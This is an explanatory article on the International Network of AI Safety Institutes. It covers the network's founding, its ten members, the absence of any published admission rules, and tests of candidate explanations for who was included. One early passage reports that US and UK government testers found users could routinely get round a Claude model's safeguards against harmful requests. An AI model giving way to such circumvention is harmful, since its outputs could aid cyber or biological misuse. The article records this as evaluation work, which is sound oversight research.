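# Who may join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and which countries were left out

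## How the network was formed and who belongs to it

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ("the Network") is a group of government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence for risks and compare their methods. Its founding members in 2024 were the European Union and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, without changing the membership. Kenya is the only African member, and there are no members from Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. Most of the dispute over membership stems from these gaps, because the members want the whole world to adopt common ways of measuring AI, but most of the world's people live in countries outside the Network.

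### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government or government-backed body that researches and tests advanced AI systems for risks. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article in Hindustan Times, gives nearly the same definition but adds developing the science of measurement. That addition matters because nobody yet has a settled method for finding out what a large AI model can do.

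*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes this type of institute, drawing mainly on the British, American and Japanese ones. They were technical government bodies that worked on the safety of advanced AI and left the rest of AI policy to other agencies. They had no regulatory powers, so they could examine a model and report what they found, but could not order the developer to fix anything.

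Most of the work is evaluation, which means running a model through many tasks to learn how it behaves and whether it could help someone, say, carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. In one early case, reported by TIME, the American and British institutes shared preliminary findings in November 2024 from testing an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the US company Anthropic. This was pre-deployment testing, which outsiders do before a developer releases a model. The institutes tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities, its skill at software development, and its safeguards against answering harmful requests. Both found that users could routinely get round the safeguards.

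Araujo and colleagues grouped the institutes' activities under research, standards and cooperation. The research was mostly empirical. Work on standards ranged from drafting voluntary procedures, as in Japan and the United States, to setting rules that feed into regulation, as in the EU. Cooperation, the category the Network falls under, covered the institutes' role in connecting governments with companies and with each other.

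"Safety" had a fairly narrow meaning, which came from the Bletchley Declaration. Governments signed the declaration at a British summit in November 2023, and it dealt mainly with "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable that exist. Critics cited by Araujo and colleagues thought the institutes were too specialised and likely to neglect fairness and bias, or national competitiveness. Some also thought the institutes duplicated existing standards bodies, or worried that they would lose their impartiality by working so closely with AI companies. Araujo and colleagues guessed that a later wave of institutes, with more attention to innovation and the benefits of AI, might appeal more to developing countries. They gave the example of India, where the people they had in mind cared about safety but were thinking first about health, education and agriculture.

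### From Bletchley Park to San Francisco

Britain is usually credited with creating the model for AI safety institutes. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus on the most advanced AI models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute at the same summit, but it started much smaller. Araujo and colleagues put the American institute at $10 million and around a dozen staff, compared with around £100 million and dozens of researchers for the British one.

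Others followed within months. Japan set up an institute in February 2024. The EU opened its AI Office early that year, and it is much stronger than the other bodies because it regulates the AI market across the Union as well as running evaluations. Singapore gave the role to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre. Canada set aside C$50 million for an institute, and France had an AI evaluation centre. By the autumn of 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with a body they considered an AI safety institute. They left out a Chinese "AI Safety Network" because it had little visible government involvement and had published hardly anything about its work.

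The idea of joining these bodies together became official at the second summit in the series, held in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, leaders issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. The signatories were the European Union and ten high-income countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" but did not specify who the partners would be.

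Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, announced the launch of the Network at the same summit. The British and American governments have since dated its founding to November 2024, when it first met, so some accounts give the month of the summit and others give November. The membership changed between the two dates.

The change became public on 18 September 2024, when a U.S. Department of Commerce press release gave the date of the first meeting and named ten "initial members". The list omitted Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, and added Kenya, which had not. The release invited technical experts from each member's AI safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", which allowed several members without an institute to send experts.

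The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the US AI Safety Institute as the Network's first chair. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *FACT SHEET* for the event, the ten members had agreed beforehand on a joint mission statement and four areas of work: research, good practice in testing, common approaches to interpreting test results, and "global inclusion and information sharing". The sessions covered the testing of large general-purpose models, risk assessment for advanced systems, and the risks of AI-generated images, text and sound. Three of the members had already run a small joint test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as a pilot for larger ones.

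AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the Network also attended the meeting. The ten members had joined before agreeing on how the Network would run, and they still had to discuss its structure and how often it would meet.

### The ten members and their institutes

The founding dates of the American, British, EU, Japanese and Singaporean bodies in the table come from Araujo and colleagues. The current names of the Canadian, French and Singaporean bodies come from UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the Network's July 2026 meeting.

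| Member | Body that represents it | Founded | Present name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
| European Union | AI Office, part of the European Commission | Early 2024 | European AI Office |
| France | AI evaluation centre at first, then a new national institute | January 2025 (the national institute) | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) |
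| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| Kenya | British and American announcements name only the country | – | – |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | 2022; AISI role from May 2024 | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Korea AI Safety Institute |
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | AI Security Institute |
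| United States | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

Canada opened its institute about a week before the San Francisco meeting, and South Korea about a week after. France created INESIA the following January. Australia announced an institute only in November 2025, a year after it became a founding member of the network. TIME reported from San Francisco that all nine countries had an AISI, but South Korea, France and Australia did not yet have one. Araujo and colleagues' count of seven, made a few weeks earlier, leaves out three of the ten members, Australia, Kenya and South Korea.

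### New names in London and Washington

The two oldest institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February, keeping the initials. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Canada's institute uses the same acronym, which causes some confusion. The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

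After the US institute was renamed CAISI, the American description of the Network's purpose changed. In 2024, Raimondo had spoken of coordination with "allies and like-minded partners" and of the dangers of advancing too fast. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described CAISI's participation as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also credited CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, although the institute did not get that name until seven months later.

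The United States renamed its centre again in 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. By 12 October news reports were calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its duties representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping ensure American dominance of international standards. This language is very different from that of the Seoul Statement, but the work on evaluation methods has continued under each name.

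It is less clear how the centre will be run. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information. In November an Associated Press investigation, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), found a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. Guidance is still coming out, including a CAISI draft on evaluating how much AI adds to what its users can do, which NIST has opened for public comment until 22 February 2027. The United States is still on the list of members, but a weaker and more political office now represents the government that first convened the Network.

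### The Network since December 2025

In early December 2025, CAISI hosted a meeting of the members in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. The members confirmed the new name, and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* did not mention a chair and explained the name as a "re-focus" on the science of measurement and evaluation. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The change was not very surprising, since by then neither of the Network's two leading governments had "safety" in the name of its own institute.

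The announcement listed the same ten members. So did both governments in February 2026, when the Network published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations and a list of unresolved questions. One point was that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, since a model's safeguards may work differently from one place to another. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* added that the members would next meet at the India AI Impact Summit, whose host, India, was not a member.

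The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. They had just finished the Network's first guidance document on best practice, written for both governments and outside evaluators. The UK AISI's account of the meeting lists the same ten members as the American announcement of September 2024. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any member has joined or left since.

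A few secondary accounts say the Network expanded in 2025, and others date its new name to February 2026. The British government's own pages rule out both claims. They list ten members in December 2025 and ten in July 2026, and they announce the new name in December 2025. The February date probably comes from the document on evaluations, where many readers first saw the new name. The phrase "initial members", used in September 2024, suggested that others would join, but more than two years later none had.

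### Developing countries and the Global South

Whether the Network excludes developing countries depends partly on which countries count as developing. The usual definition covers countries in the World Bank's low- and middle-income groups, which are based on national income per head. Kenya is the only member of the Network that fits this definition.

Many writers on AI governance prefer "Global South", a political label that covers roughly the same countries but has no fixed list of members. The label does not strictly follow geography, since Australia is in the southern hemisphere but is not included.

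Singapore is hard to classify because it is richer per head than most of Europe but belongs to the Group of 77, the bloc through which developing countries negotiate at the United Nations. The Network therefore has two members from the Global South if countries are classified by bloc, but one if they are classified by income.

When the Network was launched, the World Bank classed China as upper-middle-income, but Chinese companies were already competing at the frontier of AI. On the first day of the San Francisco meeting, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that observers thought was the first to rival OpenAI's o1 at extended reasoning. TIME called China's absence "notable" and discussed it in the context of growing tension with the United States. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, told the meeting in a recorded speech that the Chinese Communist Party must not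 write the rules. China's absence therefore probably has more to do with its rivalry with the United States than with its level of development, so it is weak evidence about how the Network treats poorer countries.

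## What the founding documents say about who may join

The Network has no published rule for admitting new members. Its three founding texts, all from 2024, are the Seoul Statement of May, the American announcement of September, and the Mission Statement, which the members adopted in San Francisco on 21 November. These texts describe the bodies and countries that belong to the Network. Nearly all the phrases in them that look like entry requirements only describe countries that were already members.

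### What an entry rule needs

A complete entry rule has a condition for joining, someone who decides whether a country has met it, and a way to apply. Without a condition, the existing members can admit whomever they like. If nobody is responsible for deciding, a country that thinks it qualifies has nobody to convince, and without a procedure it does not know where to start.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, has written rules for admitting countries. A minister from the country first commits in writing to support the organisation's recommendations, take an active part in its work and let it assess the country's laws and practice. The Plenary, the members' decision-making meeting, then arranges a high-level visit to check the commitment and judge whether the country could reach a satisfactory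 standard within three years. After reading the visitors' report, the Plenary may invite the country to join as an observer. If it decides against that, it can appoint a contact group to work out with the country's authorities when they will be ready.

The FATF is still not easy to join. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, a candidate must be "strategically important", which depends on things like its population, GDP and banking sector. But a country that falls short at least knows what it lacks and whom to talk to.

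Governments have written down conditions for joining AI bodies too. The *Terms of Reference* (2022) of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) begin by reserving the partnership for countries that share the values in the OECD's recommendation on AI. The condition is loose, but any government can read the recommendation and see whether it agrees.

### "Key partners" in Seoul

The leaders who signed the Seoul Statement wanted a network "among key partners". They did not define the phrase, and a country would struggle to tell whether it qualified, since a partner is "key" only if the others think so. The wording suggests that they expected a selective group, but does not indicate how they would choose its members.

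In the text that the UK government published, the signatories commend the work of creating or expanding "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes" that research AI safety, test systems or write guidance. They were praising work already under way, and the later paragraph in which they announce the network does not mention institutes, so the phrase is probably not a requirement that members have one. Even if it were, the word "including" leaves room for other kinds of public body.

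Signing the statement did not determine membership either. Kenya joined without signing, while Germany and Italy signed but did not become members. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts Germany and Italy as "potential members" at the time of the Seoul summit. It also notes that the signatories left leadership and voting undecided. CSIS thought that, by default, the members would act by consensus or let each country opt in to a project. If they handle admissions by consensus, any member could block a new one, although no published text sets out such a veto.

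### The American announcements

The closest thing to a membership condition appears in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), a U.S. Department of Commerce press release from the first day of the Seoul summit. Raimondo announced a network of AISIs and similar public research bodies "focused on AI safety and committed to international cooperation". To fit that description, a government would need a state-backed scientific office focused on AI safety and some willingness to cooperate.

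But Raimondo was speaking for one government, about whom the American institute planned to work with, and none of the later texts repeats her wording in full. According to the release, the American institute was already collaborating with the institutes of Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore, and with the EU's AI Office. Together with the United States, these make up six of the eventual ten members, and the question of their eligibility had probably never come up.

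In the September release, the U.S. Department of Commerce asked for experts from "each member's AI safety institute, or equivalent government-backed scientific office". The words "each member's" show that the department was telling countries that already belonged which of their offices should send people to San Francisco. If members also had to have an institute, the department applied that requirement loosely, because CSIS found that Kenya and Australia had yet to state clearly whether they would set one up. An "equivalent" office might have been enough, but the department did not explain what made an office equivalent.

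The other well-known phrase from that release, "allies and like-minded partners", comes from Raimondo's own remarks. She was describing the Biden administration's work on AI in general, and called coordination with friendly governments one of the "levers" it was pulling. The phrase is decent evidence of which governments she wanted to work with. As an entry condition, it would be nearly useless to an applicant, since only existing members could judge who was like-minded.

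The release adds that all the members "have expressed a shared ambition to advance the science of AI safety". Any government can express that ambition, including those outside the Network.

### The Mission Statement

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) opens by describing the bodies that had gathered to launch the Network as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation" from the ten members. This is looser than the September wording. An office no longer has to be scientific or equivalent to an AISI, and it only has to "facilitate" safety work, which a ministry might do without testing any models. The looser wording suited a group in which several governments had no institute yet. But the members also called their institutes and offices "technical organisations", which a coordinating ministry would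 not normally be.

The sentence records who met in San Francisco on a particular day. A country with an office that facilitates AI safety and evaluation could fit the description and still not be a member.

The texts also differ on what a member is. In the American announcement, the members are countries and the European Union, each with an institute or something like one. In the Mission Statement, the institutes and offices launch the Network, and the European one comes from the European Commission. In July 2026, UK AISI also described the Network as bringing together institutes. If institutes are the members, a government has to build one before joining, whereas if countries are the members, a foreign ministry could ask for a place straight away and sort out the technical side later.

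The Mission Statement contains no admissions procedure. This is unsurprising, because the members agreed on its text before they met and, according to NIST's fact sheet, left governance and structure for the meeting itself.

### The inclusion pledge

The members promised in the Mission Statement to engage countries "at all levels of development". This commits them to dealing with developing countries, but not to admitting them to the network.

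Where the founding documents refer to poorer countries, they present them as partners in conversation or as beneficiaries, not as future members. In a passage that NIST quotes, the members hope to see the benefits of AI innovation "shared amongst countries at all stages of development". The Seoul signatories had likewise wanted the benefits "shared equitably around the globe".

The ten members could therefore keep the pledge in full without admitting another member. They could publish guidance, run workshops or invite officials to a meeting. In San Francisco, scientists from non-member governments had already joined the discussion without their governments becoming members.

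The members made inclusion one of their areas of work, not a rule about who may be a member. They also called the Network "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world" and recognised "the importance of cultural and linguistic diversity". The actual list of members does not fit well with either phrase, so it is fair to question whether the membership suits the Network's aims. But that mismatch does not make the pledge of inclusion an offer of membership.

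### No procedure, and a proposal for one

Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) found in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that the Network had no "formally articulated procedures for determining eligibility or making decisions". They saw it more as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body in its own right. It had no secretariat, and the British and American institutes organised the meetings and the sharing of information, sometimes with help from other agencies such as the US State Department. A government that wanted to join would presumably have had to approach one of these two institutes.

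Other think tanks also treated membership as an open question. CSIS asked whether the Network would stay closed or admit any country that wanted to join, and suggested requiring a minimum level of capacity. The Future Society's *Safer together* (2024), an article on the OECD's AI policy site, urged the members to use the San Francisco meeting to establish "clear criteria and terms for membership". It also proposed a secretariat to manage admissions and draft terms of reference. One option was to house the secretariat in an organisation such as the UN or the OECD, partly because that would make it easier to work with countries that had no institute, though it might slow responses to new risks.

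Adan and colleagues took the phrase "initial members" as a hint that the ten wanted to expand, and they worked out the most detailed scheme for doing it. It has three tiers:

| Tier | Who would qualify | What they would get | What they would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an established AISI or an equivalent national body | A full vote, leadership of working groups, all shared resources | Active participation in everything, and practical help such as hosting meetings |
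| Associate member | Countries with some focus on AI safety whose government work on it is still at an early stage | A place in working groups and some shared resources, but no vote | Contributions to working groups and shared information |
| Observer member | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies with relevant expertise | A place in particular projects or working groups, and selected resources | Expert advice and help with public engagement |

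The associate tier is the most relevant one for developing countries, because it would admit governments that were just starting out. Adan and colleagues did not want every country to found an institute just to join, which they thought could waste resources, and they mentioned regional institutes as an alternative. They also suggested that joint funding could help members that could not afford to take part.

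Applied strictly in November 2024, the scheme would probably have made two founders, Kenya and Australia, associates, because neither had an established institute. Adan and colleagues also saw associate status as suitable for countries with serious safety work that the core members were reluctant to work with closely, because of weak cybersecurity or for geopolitical reasons, even if those countries met the condition for core membership. China was their main example.

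The proposal is stronger on the conditions for joining than on the other parts of an entry rule. Core members would vote on the Network's decisions, presumably including admissions, and Adan and colleagues expected them to set the criteria for observers. But the proposal does not describe how a country would apply or what evidence it would have to show. It is also unclear where countries with no safety work belong. The summary of the tiers lets "other countries" in as observers, but the longer explanation reserves observer status for "actors other than countries" and then gives government representatives as an example.

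Adan and colleagues saw a drawback in having any membership rules. Once the Network made its relationships formal, some countries or companies might find that their official status was lower than they had expected. An informal group can avoid disputes over this by never telling anyone their status. This may be one reason the members did not address who may join, though none of them has said so publicly.

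### What the members have published since

As of early December 2026, the members have published no terms of reference, application route or definition of observer status, under either the network's old name or its new one. They may have agreed on rules in private, but a country can't use unpublished rules to work out whether it qualifies.

The Network did not set out terms for joining when it changed its name in December 2025. The UK government announced its new role as Network Coordinator and said that it would help shape rigorous approaches to measurement. It described the members as "representing major global economies", but this cannot be a condition, because Kenya is a member while India and Brazil, which have much larger economies, are not. In February 2026 UK AISI described the coordinator's task for the year as turning what the members had learned into best-practice documents. Neither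 account gives the coordinator any part in admissions. The February text also refers to the role "in 2026", so another member may take over, and a government that spent this year making its case to the UK might have to start again with the new coordinator.

In March 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked about the British institute's global partnerships. In a reply recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that the Network "brings together international partners". Nearly two years after Seoul, ministers were still using the term "partners" without a definition.

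*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the members' first guidance document, was published under NAAIMES, the initials of the Network's new name. It is more open about its audience. It is written for third-party evaluators, whose work the members expect governments "in the Network and outside of it" to need. Outside governments can use the guidance freely, but the document doesn't explain how they might join the Network.

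The members have also not published who may attend meetings as an observer, or on what terms. Companies and civil society organisations attended the Seoul meeting in July 2026, but without published terms they have no claim to a place at the next one. The FATF, by contrast, approved a detailed explanation of its criteria for observer organisations in October 2025. An applicant must be an intergovernmental body with a stated role in fighting illicit finance, endorse the FATF's standards and be able to contribute to the work. It has a better chance if it represents a region that is underrepresented in the FATF.

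## Which unwritten rules could explain the ten names

The Network has no published rule for admission, so the best evidence of how it got its members is the list of names. Five unwritten rules look plausible. Governments might have needed an AI safety institute, a signature on the Seoul Statement, friendly relations with the United States, or companies working at the frontier of AI. Or the members might have wanted every region of the world represented.

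A rule counts as necessary if every member met it, and as sufficient if every government that met it became a member. Both tests use the facts as of November 2024, when the Network first met, because some members had changed considerably a year later.

To test whether a rule was sufficient, we also need governments that might have joined but did not. We can find them among the signatories of a second, wider statement that ministers signed at the Seoul summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* lists 27 countries and the EU as signatories. These include all ten members of the Network, including Kenya, and eighteen countries that did not join.

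| Candidate rule | Did every member meet it? | Did every government that met it get in? |
|---|---|---|
| Having an AI safety institute | No. Australia and Kenya had none, and South Korea's had not opened | Yes. All seven jurisdictions known to have one, or something close to one, were members |
| Having signed the Seoul Statement | No. Kenya had not signed | No. Germany and Italy had signed |
| Being a US ally | No. Singapore and Kenya had no defence treaty with the United States | No. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Türkiye and the Philippines had one |
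| Being home to frontier AI development | No. Australia and Kenya were not | No. China and, on a broad definition, the United Arab Emirates were |
| Giving each region a voice | No. Several members came from regions that already had one | No. Latin America, South Asia and the Middle East had willing signatories in Seoul but got no seat |

None of the five rules passes both tests.

### The signature rule, step by step

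The signature rule is the easiest to check, because the UK government published the signatories' names. Nine of the ten members had signed the Seoul Statement: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not, so a signature was not required for membership.

Nine of the eleven signatories became members. Germany and Italy did not, so signing was not sufficient either. Predicting the membership from the list of signatories would have wrongly included Germany and Italy and left out Kenya.

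That is a good score for such a simple rule. Charlotte Hamilton wrote in *International Network of A.I. Safety Institutes launched*, a note from the British law firm Burges Salmon, that Germany and Italy "may be obvious new recruits" because they had signed.

But the rule explains little, because somebody first had to decide which governments would sign. According to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, leaders agreed the statement at their own session on 21 May, the day before the ministers met. The eleven signatories were the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, Singapore and South Korea, which co-hosted the summit with Britain. The hosts had probably done most of the selecting before that session, when they decided which leaders to invite.

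### Institutes and the capacity behind them

The institute rule is also wrong about three countries. It leaves out Australia, Kenya and South Korea, which were all members, but it doesn't include any non-members. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an AISI or something similar in October 2024, and all seven were members. South Korea nearly qualified, since it had announced its institute at the Seoul summit and opened it a week after the San Francisco meeting.

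Australia and Kenya are more serious exceptions, since neither had said clearly whether it would found an institute. CSIS took the inclusion of Australia, Kenya and France as a sign that more institutes were coming. This suggests that a government could join first and build its institute later.

Even among the seven, some governments seem to have designated an institute because they needed one for the Network. The European Commission gave the AI Office its safety institute duties when the Network was announced, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a briefing by the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The Commission had originally designed the office around the EU's AI Act. More than 100 days after its launch, the office still had no chief scientist and no head for its AI safety unit, and the think tank argued that it was not really an AISI. Singapore likewise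 gave the role to an existing research centre in the same month as the Seoul summit. So the institutes match the members partly because governments were preparing to take part.

Perhaps a body had to have the capacity to do the work, whatever it was called. CSIS reviewed members' public statements and spoke to officials about their budgets, staff and plans. It found that most annual budgets were around $10 million. The British institute had far more, about £50 million ($65 million) a year. The US government had asked Congress for an increase of $47.7 million to cover its institute and other work on AI research, standards and testing. Canada had pledged C$50 million, which the Centre for Future Generations reported was for five years, or about C$10 million a year.

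The more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff, most of them technical experts. Officials told CSIS that the AI Office's safety unit would probably have about 50. CSIS also sorted the members' plans into nine functions. Most members intended to focus on the same seven, which included technical research, testing models, publishing guidelines and promoting them abroad.

CSIS saw this overlap as a good basis for cooperation. But the overlap does not fully explain the membership, because the budget and staff figures come from established institutes and are little help in judging what Kenya or Australia could contribute.

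The sums are also small enough that many countries outside the Network could have paid them. Germany's federal government told parliament that it had provided about €7.9 million in 2024 for interdisciplinary research on safe and ethically responsible AI, and that it was giving €50 million a year to five university AI centres (Bundesregierung, 2025). This money did not pay for a government team testing frontier models, so the comparison is loose, but a lack of money is unlikely to explain Germany's absence. National wealth does not explain the list well either. Of the eighteen countries that signed the ministerial statement and stayed outside the Network, ten were high-income, including Switzerland, the Netherlands and Saudi Arabia.

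### Australia, a member without an institute

Australia did not have an AISI in November 2024, but its national science agency, CSIRO, was investing A$2.2 million a year in research on the risks of AI-generated content, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's fact sheet for the San Francisco meeting. CSIRO would fit the looser American wording about an "equivalent government-backed scientific office", so Australia may have met a weaker version of the institute rule.

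However, a ministry in effect held Australia's seat instead of the agency, at least at the members' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) said it attended the meeting itself. For that summer's joint test of AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, it drew on outside experts from CSIRO's Data61 unit, the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, the Gradient Institute and Mileva Security Labs.

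This worked well enough for Australia to take a leading part. Australia collaborated with Canada on the Network's research agenda for managing the risks of AI-generated content, and contributed to both halves of the agent test, one on cybersecurity and the other on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. CSIS had suggested a smaller role for Australia, with the American, British and Singaporean institutes taking on more responsibility and countries such as Kenya and Australia contributing in more specialised ways.

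Australia now seems to fit the institute rule better. The German industry association Bitkom counts it among the countries with a comparable institute, according to Euro Security's *Germany’s AI security needs its own centre of excellence*. If the 2024 choices were judged by today's facts, Kenya would be the only clear exception, and the rule would seem to explain those choices much better than it does.

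### Germany, Italy and France

Germany and Australia had both signed the Seoul Statement and neither had an AISI, but only Australia became a member of the Network. The most obvious difference is that Germany could already take part through the EU. Adan and colleagues noted before the San Francisco meeting that Germany and Italy were participating only through the EU.

The Mission Statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes names the European Commission, not the EU's member states. The Commission sends its AI Office, and *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025) calls the office "a member of the Network". The office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests on AI agents that summer.

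But France is also in the EU, and it has its own seat. Unlike Germany and Italy, France had a national evaluation programme. Two French public bodies, the measurement laboratory LNE and the computer science institute Inria, announced in May 2024 that they would work together to test general-purpose AI models. The French government had not yet called this an AISI, but Araujo and colleagues included it in their count of seven. The Centre for Future Generations left Germany and Italy out of its comparison because they had announced few details of their plans.

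France was also due to host the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The American organisers wanted to start the Network's technical work in time for that summit, so leaving out the host would have been awkward. Either reason might be enough to explain France's membership, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

There is little official explanation for the absence of Germany and Italy. The American announcement of the ten members gave no reason. The German government touched on the subject in July 2025, when it answered a question from the AfD party's parliamentary group about international cooperation on AI standards. It wrote that the governments in Seoul had wanted to include research programmes and supervisory authorities as well as safety institutes. On that reading, Germany could have taken part without a safety institute. The government did not mention that Germany had no seat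 of its own, but the AfD had not asked about that.

Germany also has a research body with a name close to "AI Safety Institute", the Institute for AI Safety and Security at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. DLR's *Overcoming borders for safe AI* (2025) describes joint projects with Japan's AISI, including a plan to connect DLR's software for checking data quality with Japanese tools for evaluating AI. Checking data quality is different from testing frontier models, and the plan dates from a year after the Network's first meeting, so it is not good evidence that Germany met the institute rule in 2024. But it does show that a German institute could work closely with a member's institute while Germany had no seat.

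The German government decided on 8 June 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit, that it needed a dedicated institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). The institute started with staff from the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, which supervises markets such as telecoms. At the end of August the government announced that the institute would be in Berlin, at least for its first phase.

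Pralle and colleagues also give a reason why the EU's seat might not be enough for Germany. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole Union, but each country is still responsible for its own national security. They argue that until Germany builds its own capacity, it will depend heavily on what foreign institutes choose to share about the risks. If they are right, the EU could speak for Germany on regulation but much less well on the security risks that many AISIs study.

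### Allies and like-minded partners

American officials were open about wanting friendly governments in the Network. At its launch, Raimondo spoke of "cooperation with our allies" and hoped that societies respecting human rights would write the rules for AI. CSIS also saw the Network as a chance to extend American leadership, partly because any common practices would mostly affect US companies.

The rule is easiest to test if "ally" means a country with a mutual defence treaty with the United States. Most of the national members had one, but Singapore and Kenya did not. Many treaty allies were also outside the network. The EU's seat might explain why Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain had no seats of their own, but it does not explain the absence of Türkiye or the Philippines, which had both signed the ministerial statement in Seoul.

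New Zealand is another awkward case. It is the only member of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group that is not in the Network. The other four members, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, very likely considered it like-minded.

A looser rule would be that the United States had to be comfortable with every member. All ten fit this rule, and it would explain China's absence. But nearly all the eighteen countries from Seoul that were left out would probably fit it too, so the United States' comfort may have been necessary for membership but not sufficient.

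### Frontier development and the United Arab Emirates

One plausible rule is that the members are the countries that build advanced AI, since the network tests it. How well this rule fits the ten names depends on which systems count as advanced.

Most of the members would fail a rule that required them to have a developer of advanced AI, if "advanced" were defined narrowly. The EU's AI Act has special requirements for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and CSIS noted that almost all the developers of such models were American. Australia and Kenya had no company near that level, but the US government listed both as members.

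A broader definition lets in more of the members, but it also lets in the United Arab Emirates. Adan and colleagues named the UAE and China as non-members that were developing AI close to the frontier. The UAE is the better test of the two, because China's rivalry with the United States would keep it out under almost any rule.

The UAE had two leading AI developers. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, built the Falcon language models, and G42 was a large AI company. Both were among the sixteen organisations that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, promising to take input from governments and AI safety institutes when deciding which risks would be unmanageable. But the UAE government was not a member of the institutes' network.

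The UAE's ministers had also signed the wider Seoul statement, and the country could easily fund an institute. Developing frontier AI was therefore not enough for membership, unless "frontier" is defined so narrowly that most of the members don't qualify either. The UAE had not signed the leaders' statement and was not among the seven jurisdictions with an AISI. This case can't show which of these mattered more, or whether the UAE wanted to join.

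### A voice for each region

Europe has three seats, for the EU, France and the United Kingdom. Four members are in Asia and the Pacific, two are in North America and one is in Africa. If the members had wanted one representative from each region, they would have chosen a very different list.

The missing regions had plenty of candidates. Chile, Mexico, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all signed the ministerial statement in Seoul. Any of them could have represented its region, although some might have raised political difficulties.

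A regional rule seems to help explain only Kenya's membership. It would explain why the Network wanted an African country, but not why it chose Kenya over Nigeria or Rwanda, which had also signed the ministerial statement.

### The combination that fits best

The list makes most sense if a government had to meet two conditions. It had to have signed the Seoul Statement, and it had to have either its own evaluation body or no other seat through which to take part.

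This combination correctly sorts all eleven signatories into members and non-members. Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore and the United States qualify because they had a suitable body. Australia and South Korea qualify because they had no other way to be represented. Germany and Italy do not qualify, because they had no body of their own to send and the EU was already a member. The combination does not explain Kenya, which the other members probably added for a separate reason, such as wanting at least one African or developing country.

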